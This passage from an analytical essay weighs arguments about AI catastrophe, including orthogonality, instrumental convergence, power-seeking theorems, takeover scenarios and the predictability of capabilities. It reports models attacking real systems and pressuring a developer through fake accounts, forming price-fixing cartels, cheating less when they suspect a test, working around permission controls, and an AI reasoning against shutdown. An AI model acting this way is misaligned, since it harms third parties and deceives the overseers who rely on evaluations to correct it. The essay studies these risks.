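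As Bostrom notes, the fourth step fails if an agent has a strong enough competing desire. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity and feel some pull to do so, but spend the money on something else. Even if every step held, people might not like the result. For instance, a machine that followed the true morality might object to how humans treat animals and act accordingly.

AI systems now provide some evidence on the link between moral judgement and action. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in Andon Labs' simulations, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization".

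A more serious case came from AISI's security tests in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI asked the company's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but left it connected to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

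A defender of the third step could answer that a model can write that an act is wrong without fully understanding that it is wrong. That may be true of current models. But the defender would then need a test of understanding other than good behaviour, because otherwise no bad behaviour could count as evidence against the third step.

### Failures without a steady goal

The argument so far depends on a capable system having a goal and sticking to it. Grace questions this. A thermostat tends to keep a room at 20 degrees, but it does nothing more to secure that temperature. More elaborate systems could also be useful without pursuing one outcome at every opportunity. An AI could run a supermarket chain much as a sensible manager would, without planning to remake the world to increase profits.

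Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently aim at the wrong thing or because they behave erratically. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilograms too high has a bias of 3 and no variance. If it instead reads 3 kilograms too high half the time and 3 too low the other half, it has no bias and a variance of 9. If it is equally likely to read 1 or 5 kilograms too high, its bias is 3, so its squared bias is 9, and its variance is 4. Variance then makes up 4/13, or about 31 per cent, of the sum of the two. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence".

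The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model from China. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice science questions to fixing faults in real software. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from inconsistency. This could have been because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent, although they succeeded about as often.

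Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer mistakes on every group of questions. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the inconsistent share stayed level or rose, though these results were quite noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models grew, they improved faster at identifying the right target than at moving towards it steadily.

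Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently. However, they measure the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, or variance, and that share can rise even when variance falls. For example, if a smaller model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger model has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15, the inconsistent share rises from 40 to 75 per cent, although the larger model is more reliable in both respects.

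A system can also be inconsistent from one run to the next but quite purposeful within a run. If each of AISI's 43 runs scores 1 when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions and 0 when it didn't, the average is 9/43, or about 0.21, which gives a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.17. The variance, which measures inconsistency between runs, makes up 79 per cent of the total. Yet in one run, the model used fake accounts to put pressure on a real developer, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

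The tasks in the study also had clear correct answers, which the models' training had presumably rewarded. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, consistent errors could dominate, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more accurately. They also found that averaging several answers reduces inconsistency. The average of ten answers has a tenth of the variance and the same bias. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

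### Changing the training and comparing models

To find out whether capability determines goals, researchers can keep a system's capability roughly constant and change its training. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user wasn't told about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were hostile or dangerous, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The modified model gave them much less often on a wider set of questions.

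In another version, the code had the same kinds of security holes, but the user had requested them for a computer security class. The bad answers almost disappeared. Both models had learned to write insecure code, so the difference in their answers came from the purpose the examples implied, not from skill.

Two models with about the same abilities behaved very differently, which supports the orthogonality thesis. But the researchers trained for one bad habit and got many, which complicates the thesis because it suggests that a trained system's traits aren't fully independent. The connection between traits might help developers if good habits spread as easily as bad ones.

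Companies' own tests are harder to interpret because they compare models that differ in both capability and training. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's tests of whether models use credentials or files without authorisation. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The gap between the last two is too small to mean much. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier model in the same series, on tasks with checkable results. So capability rose while unauthorised behaviour fell to less than a tenth of its earlier rate.

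In other comparisons, the newer model behaved worse. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated businesses, against 4 of 12 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models with identical tendencies would differ this much about one time in ten. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

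| Behaviour | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of credentials or files | Mythos 5: 39% of scenarios | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Price-fixing cartels in a simulated business | Opus 4.8: 4 of 12 runs | Fable 5: 9 of 12 runs |

As models have improved, their behaviour has moved in both directions, most likely because training changed from one model to the next. If capability determined goals, behaviour should have moved steadily in one direction. This evidence covers only a few releases from two companies, all of them below superintelligence.

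Better behaviour also doesn't necessarily mean less danger. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, records that the company considered the model its best-aligned so far but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If one model misbehaves a tenth as often as another but does twenty times as much harm each time, its expected harm is twice as great.

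### When a model suspects a test

Tests of AI models can be misleading if the models behave differently when they suspect a test, just as a driver who slows down on seeing a police car gives the police a poor idea of how fast people drive. OpenAI says that current models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Models can behave very differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which the author calls very tentative, that gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without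 it and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2 would therefore have seemed to cheat about a fifth as often in a test it recognised as in one it didn't.

Recognition has become common. AISI reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. Suppose, with otherwise invented figures, that a model breaks the rules 2 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test cases, the testers will observe a rate of

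0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30% ≈ 3.1%.

If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of cases in ordinary use, the rate there will be

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 30% ≈ 27%.

A second model that broke the rules 3.1 per cent of the time everywhere would get the same test result. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 is more like the first model than the second, but its 3.1 per cent rate in Anthropic's tests can't rule that out.

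Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside the model as well as in its written reasoning. In 43 per cent of the records from an automated audit, investigators linked Mythos 5.2's internal awareness of a test to a substantive choice it made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 (discussed in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

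Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test and so not real. A model that does no harm in ordinary use might attack simulated people for this reason, and a test would then exaggerate the danger. But the people in AISI's original test were real, and the model's mistaken belief that they weren't did not protect them.

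These two effects make it hard to say why newer models behave better in tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Either explanation would account for the same test scores, but a model that behaved better because it recognised the evaluation would be expected to behave worse outside it.

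Records of real use avoid part of this problem. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety checks or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, which fits the view that an AI can cause harm without a drive to dominate. Even at that rate, ten million outputs could include up to a thousand such cases. Monitoring can also miss cases, and a model that knows it is monitored may treat ordinary work as another test.

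Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a model attacks people it believes to be simulated, it is capable of the attack and its training didn't prevent it. Good behaviour in the same circumstances deserves less weight, because a model that holds back when it suspects a test may behave differently without one.

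## Whether danger can be predicted when the goals are unknown

If tests can't reliably show what an AI system's goals are, people might still predict some of its behaviour by looking for things that help with almost any goal. Similarly, a border guard who knows nothing about a traveller's plans can guess that the traveller would rather keep their passport than lose it, because a passport is useful whether they have come to study, trade or visit an aunt.

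The premise that many possible goals would bring a superintelligence into conflict with people depends on this kind of prediction. If such prediction works, people could expect danger without knowing the machine's goal or how it would act.

### Means that suit many ends

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom took up the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, and we wouldn't normally call that a drive. Bostrom instead used the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.

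He lists five of these means. An agent is more likely to reach its goal if it survives, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires more resources. Even a modest goal could lead to unlimited demand for resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that there are 32. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if the machine gives up nothing to get the resources and has no other use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

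Agents can come into conflict without wanting opposite things. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they become rivals. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. The AI would also have a reason to resist being switched off, even if it didn't fear death, because the ball is less likely to reach the top if the AI isn't running.

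The visitor being driven to the airport could predict where the journey would end only because they knew the driver's goal. Instrumental convergence is supposed to work even when the goal is unknown, but it predicts less. Bostrom warns that an agent's actions may still be hard to foresee, because a superintelligence could find ways of getting resources that nobody has thought of.

He also allows exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win other agents' trust, for example by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting them verify it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, goes further and argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the whole approach needs an account of what it means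 to "promote" a goal. Buying a lottery ticket slightly raises someone's chance of affording a house, but it would be odd to predict from this that everyone who wants a house will buy a ticket.

### Counting end states

Suppose a machine has to choose between two actions. The first lets it choose later among nine end states. The second leads to a tenth, in which people have switched the machine off. An observer who does not know which end state the machine prefers gives each a one in ten chance of being its favourite. The first action is best whenever the favourite is among the nine, so it is best 90 per cent of the time. The machine will therefore usually avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

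In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind for a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The agent always acts to collect as much reward as possible. They take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it, so that the same rewards fall on different states. If one action offers a copy of every option that another offers, then, under certain conditions, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

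Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent can obtain across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks gets 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

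The video game Pac-Man is one example. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that it never leaves, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other situations. For most ways of assigning rewards, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time will therefore avoid immediate death, even though most of those rewards are unrelated to the game's score.

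Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover only perfect agents in finite, fully observable environments, whereas trained systems are rarely perfect. They conjecture, but do not prove, that perfect agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also point out that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so some rewards are more likely than others.

### Objections to the count

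In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random. He disputes the inference that an agent will try to get something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop better technology first. The paperclip machine could keep acquiring resources because Bostrom assumed that doing so had no drawbacks for it.

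Gallow's results also show how much the 90 per cent figure depends on the machine being able to choose later. Suppose the first action leads to one of the nine end states at random. Its value to the machine is the average of nine unknown values, which is as likely to be below the value of the tenth state as above it, so the machine avoids being switched off only half the time. Gallow proves that the odds are even for any two actions with different expected consequences in a one-off decision, provided that the observer's uncertainty about each outcome's value is independent of the others and symmetric around the same average.

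When a decision has several stages, he does find a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. He also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving one's desires. But having more choices later isn't the same as living longer or owning more, and he concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. However, most of what an AI does in the world happens in stages, and money and computing power usually increase later choices. The 90 per cent case is therefore a better model than the 50 per cent one for an agent with a long project, as long as getting the money or computing power doesn't set the project back too much.

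Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an action that makes possible everything the alternative does and more. But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and he disputes the assumption that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can always rank its options by power.

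His proof uses an example with ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, and content with every outcome except one, will rule out the bad one. An agent that is hard to please, and wants only one outcome, will raise the chance of that one, because 1/4 is better than the 1/9 it would get from the first option. No ranking of the two options by power could predict both choices.

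The same difference matters when an attempt to gain power might fail. Suppose the machine can accept the tenth end state or try to take control, with a probability p of success. If it succeeds, it can choose among the other nine states, and if it fails, it gets the worst possible value, 0. If the ten values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of the nine is 0.9 on average. The machine tries if the tenth value is less than p times the best of the nine, which happens with probability

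0.9 × p.

| What the machine values | Chance that it tries if p = 50% | Chance that it tries if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten values spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 45% | 9% |
| One end state worth 1, the others worth 0 | 90% | 90% |
| One end state worth 0, the others worth 1 | 10% | 10% |

An observer who knows that the attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success might therefore put the chance that the machine will try at 9 per cent or 90 per cent, depending on the kind of values they assume it has. If the values are spread evenly, the machine becomes more likely to try as its chance of success rises. Such a machine could behave well while it is weak and stop when it is stronger, without any change in its goals.

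This fits Tarsney's conclusion that instrumental convergence is much more informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power than about agents that live among many rivals, where seeking power is risky. He adds that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has complete power over the pizza. They become rivals only if they want different toppings and won't give way.

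The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the assumption that shuffled goals are a guide to the goals an AI would have. He uses himself as an example, since he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one. His upbringing made some values far more probable than others, and an AI's training could do the same.

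He also argues that seeking some power is very different from seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Nearly everyone wants money, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An AI would have to care very little about anything else to be willing to disempower humanity for the sake of its goal.

Thorstad is right that counting possible goals can't replace evidence about training, but his evidence that training works is weaker than this argument. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. But a model can say that an action would harm people and still take it, as Mythos 5 did in the simulated security tests.

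### How ignorance divides the possibilities

One of Thorstad's examples changes the number of states without changing the danger. He replaces the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, and does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem that seemed to show that agents avoid being switched off now shows that they tend to go to Dreamland.

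Suppose an observer splits the tenth end state into 81 versions, according to how many sheep the machine counts. There are now 90 end states, and if each is equally likely to be the machine's favourite, the chance that it prefers a harmless one is 81/90, or 90 per cent. The split has reversed the prediction, even though the observer has learned nothing about the machine.

A defender of the theorem could reply that no sensible machine would care how many sheep it counts, so the 81 versions should be treated as one. That is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what the machine values, and the count was supposed to need no such assumption.

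Any argument that gives outcomes equal probabilities because nobody knows better depends on how the outcomes are listed. If the list is survival and extinction, extinction gets 50 per cent. If survival is split into flourishing and surviving under a machine's control, extinction gets 33 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about the subject has no reason to prefer one list to the other.

Nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do or describe how it might kill people. This unpredictability alone is not enough to conclude that it will kill everyone or that people are safe.

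Predicting danger from unknown goals requires some further fact, and one candidate is that people can live only in a narrow range of conditions. They need breathable air, moderate temperatures and land to grow food on. A machine that rebuilt much of the Earth for purposes unrelated to people would probably destroy some of these, just as someone who rearranges a watch's parts without caring about the time will probably stop it. This is a good reason to expect harm, but it relies on knowledge of human bodies and on the assumption that the machine would act on a huge scale and not care about people.

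Ignorance can still be a reason for caution. Drug regulators won't approve a new compound they know nothing about until somebody has shown that it is safe, even though they don't assume it is poisonous.

### Whether the outcome is easier to call than the path

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can predict how a conflict with a superintelligence would end without predicting how it would unfold. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of an AI called Sable that takes over the world. *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, explains that the story isn't a prediction. Each step may seem plausible alone, but the chance of that exact sequence quickly becomes very low as steps are added. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome is often more predictable than the path because many paths lead to it.

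The arithmetic can support them. A path with five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have, has a total probability of

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

Now suppose there are ten separate routes to the same outcome, each with only a 10 per cent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The outcome is likely even though each route to it, taken alone, will probably fail. Showing that each of the ten stories is unlikely would therefore not show that people are safe.

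The 65 per cent figure depends on independence. If all ten routes rely on the same weakness, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is only 10 per cent. There are many cases in between. Suppose the world's defences have an even chance of being weak or strong. Each route works 20 per cent of the time against weak defences and never against strong ones. Each still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is

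0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%.

If there is only a one in five chance that the defences are weak, but each route works half the time when they are, the chance that at least one route works falls to about 20 per cent.

Every route to a deliberate takeover requires an AI whose goals lead it to attempt one. If the chance of such an AI were 40 per cent, the chance of a deliberate takeover could not exceed 40 per cent, however many routes there were. The existence of many routes is therefore evidence that an AI would win a conflict, but not that one would occur. A failed attempt might also alert people before the AI could try again. However, people can count only the routes they have thought of, and a superintelligence might find better ones.

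### The gaps in the larger argument

Grace breaks the basic case for catastrophe into three steps: superhuman AI systems will be directed towards goals, those goals will be bad for people, and systems with bad goals will take control of the future. She calls her objections gaps and thinks some can probably be filled. Two of these gaps, discussed earlier, are that useful systems may not pursue one outcome at every opportunity and that trained values may be close enough to human ones.

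Another gap concerns how far into the future an AI's goals extend. Someone who wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't leave the board to earn money for chess lessons. Likewise, an AI that cares only about this week's task has little reason to spend years taking over the world. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because a system has to keep finding ways round obstacles. Companies want AI that can do this, so they will train for it. But a system can persist at a task that ends on Friday without caring about the next century. This distinction will offer less protection as companies assign AI to projects that last months or years.

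Grace also points out that the pressures towards goal-directed AI are finite, and that nobody has compared their strength with what a disaster would require. Economic pressure could exist without being strong enough to cause one.

She gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems could take control. One is that people will have better tools too. An AI that makes pictures would be far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 using image-generating software. Another is that employers might avoid AI systems whose values they can't verify. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, even though nobody can fully verify its goals.

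If a catastrophe requires all three of Grace's steps, its probability is found by multiplying the probability of each step given the earlier ones. The result is 51 per cent if each step has an 80 per cent chance, and 12.5 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upwards of 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively soon. To reach 90 per cent, the three steps would need to average about 97 per cent.

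Yudkowsky has given a higher figure, telling the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, his Lawfare review of the book, considers such confidence premature. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security to argue that aligning an AI is hard. Other comparisons are more hopeful. Superintelligence would develop from comparatively harmless chat assistants, whereas nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training to evolution, but engineers can pause training to test the results and make changes, which no one could do with evolution.

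Kraus adds that AI systems could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is capable enough to have useful ideas but safe enough to use.

He argues that each obstacle Sable overcomes is also a place where people could stop a misaligned AI, so the story counts against its authors' claim that such an AI would succeed. Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic, for example, so AI companies and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap, fast language models could also read a more capable AI's memories and emails to look for signs of a plot. These measures would help against the routes Sable takes, though a real superintelligence might find others.

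Kraus finds it implausible that people would do as little about safety before superintelligence as they do in the story. At the start, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful regulations. By late 2026 AISI was testing new models before their release, and OpenAI had shelved one that did poorly in alignment tests. Kraus was right that people would act, although one of AISI's tests let a model out onto the real internet.

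Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that experience with weaker systems will be enough. They compare relying on it to testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars, because no test can safely include an AI able to kill everyone. Kraus answers that this assumes a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI too powerful to stop. If capabilities increase gradually, methods that work on one generation may need only small changes for the next. He doesn't think this proves the sceptics right, because not knowing the odds is no reason to assume they are low, and even a small risk of extinction may be unacceptable.

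### Irving's 50 per cent

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (*TIME*, October 2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He says the figure is rough. It reflects that several of the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course.

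He also has more specific reasons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, to get people to act for it
- concealing its thoughts from people, which he says is increasingly common in the most capable models
- planning and coordination among many AI agents

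He argues that AI companies already train their systems for abilities very close to these.

These skills are all familiar, so this part of Irving's case doesn't depend on actions nobody could foresee. People can test for all four, although concealment makes the tests less reliable. The skills show only what an AI could do, so Irving also considers the AI's motivations and how people respond.

Uncertainty about whether an AI would cause human extinction doesn't by itself make the probability 50 per cent. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI's goals would conflict with human survival and, independently, an even chance that it could win such a conflict. If extinction requires both, its probability is 25 per cent. If there were instead two independent dangers, each with even odds and each enough to cause extinction, the probability would be 75 per cent. The estimate therefore depends on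 how the open questions combine, which is part of what people disagree about.

Irving wants a pause in AI development now. His argument depends less on the exact level of risk than on his claim that the answers will come too late. If they were likely to come in time, people could wait for them. Many people who would support a pause at a 50 per cent risk of extinction would also support one at 5 per cent. But a pause has drawbacks too, such as delaying new medicines, so the decision still requires at least a rough estimate of the risk.

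## How well the abilities of new AI systems can be predicted

People could prepare better for an AI that is very good at hacking or persuasion if they knew when one would arrive. Developers can predict one number about a new language model quite accurately before they train it, but they can't work out from that number what the model will be able to do.

A language model's *loss* measures how well it predicts text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To calculate the loss, developers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, drop the minus sign, and average the results over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

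### Scaling laws

The loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power and data, and researchers call the formulas that describe this *scaling laws*. In 2022 a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training removes. A later re-analysis gave somewhat different constants, but the curve has the same shape.

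By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text has a loss of about 1.94. Making both numbers ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

A developer can predict a large model's loss by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their losses and extending it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, released in 2023, and accurately predicted its final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

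When the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81, the probability the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 14 per cent to about 16 per cent. Nobody can tell from this whether the model will be able to write a working program, because the loss is an average over all the text. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model learns to give these answers a probability of 99 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it has learned arithmetic, but its loss has fallen by less than 0.0001.

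OpenAI also tried to predict some of GPT-4's skills directly, and succeeded on a set of programming problems by using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But on another test, in which models judged whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones before GPT-4. GPT-4 did far better than any of them, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

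### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was adding three-digit numbers. Smaller models got almost every sum wrong, but scores rose sharply once models reached a certain size.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the score rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent, which looks like almost no progress. When p reaches 90 per cent, the score is 35 per cent, and when p reaches 99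 per cent, the score is 90 per cent. A researcher who gave credit for each correct digit would have seen steady improvement. Schaeffer's team found that more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

This explains many of the jumps, but partial credit isn't always the right measure. A burglar who gets nine digits of a ten-digit code right still can't open the safe, and the owner needs to know when a burglar could open it. The owner could calculate this from a smooth curve of accuracy on single digits, but only if someone had thought to measure that curve beforehand and the trend continued.

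Some jumps in ability remain even when researchers use a different score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of attempts to predict large models from small ones, concludes that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. Since then, researchers have focused less on whether emergence is real and more on how often a skill follows a curve that they could have extrapolated in advance.

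### How often a skill follows a predictable curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier project that had tested a range of models on 46 tasks. If a task is predictable, a simple formula should connect the score y to x, a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

y = a × e^(cx) + b.

The researcher finds a, b and c from small models, then uses them to calculate a large model's score. Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly enough for this to work. As models got better at predicting text, scores on the other 28 tasks fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

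Even a good curve might not hold if the experiment changes slightly. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one set of training text looked better than another when researchers measured the models' prediction error on web pages, but worse when they measured it on program code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research teams had used. On a test of common sense, one team's scores followed a clean curve while the other's rose and fell, partly because the teams had given the models different numbers of answer choices.

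The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of tasks and from models far smaller than today's best, so it isn't an estimate of how often a leading company's forecasts fail. Companies can also choose the tasks they forecast and keep their methods fixed. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties, as happened with neural networks, which were once notoriously hard to train.

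*Small-Scale Experiments* describes the hopeful result that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even when they differ in size and design. But developers usually try to improve their data from one generation to the next. They also train models further after the models have learned to predict text, for example by rewarding correct solutions to programming problems. Each extra stage makes the final abilities harder to predict from the loss.

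### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can also measure what finished models can do and extend that trend, without using the loss at all. The most widely used measure of this kind is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, the nonprofit that compared Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.1. It is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people.

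METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity while it times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the probability of success on a task that takes people a time t is

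1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, this is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The number β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) rearranges the formula to give the horizon for any success rate p:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 12 × 1/4 = 3 hours, and the 99 per cent horizon is 12/99 hours, or about 7 minutes. The relevant horizon depends on how serious a failure would be. An employer who wants to leave an agent alone with the company's accounts needs close to 99 per cent reliability, while 50 per cent may be enough for someone who can try again after each failure.

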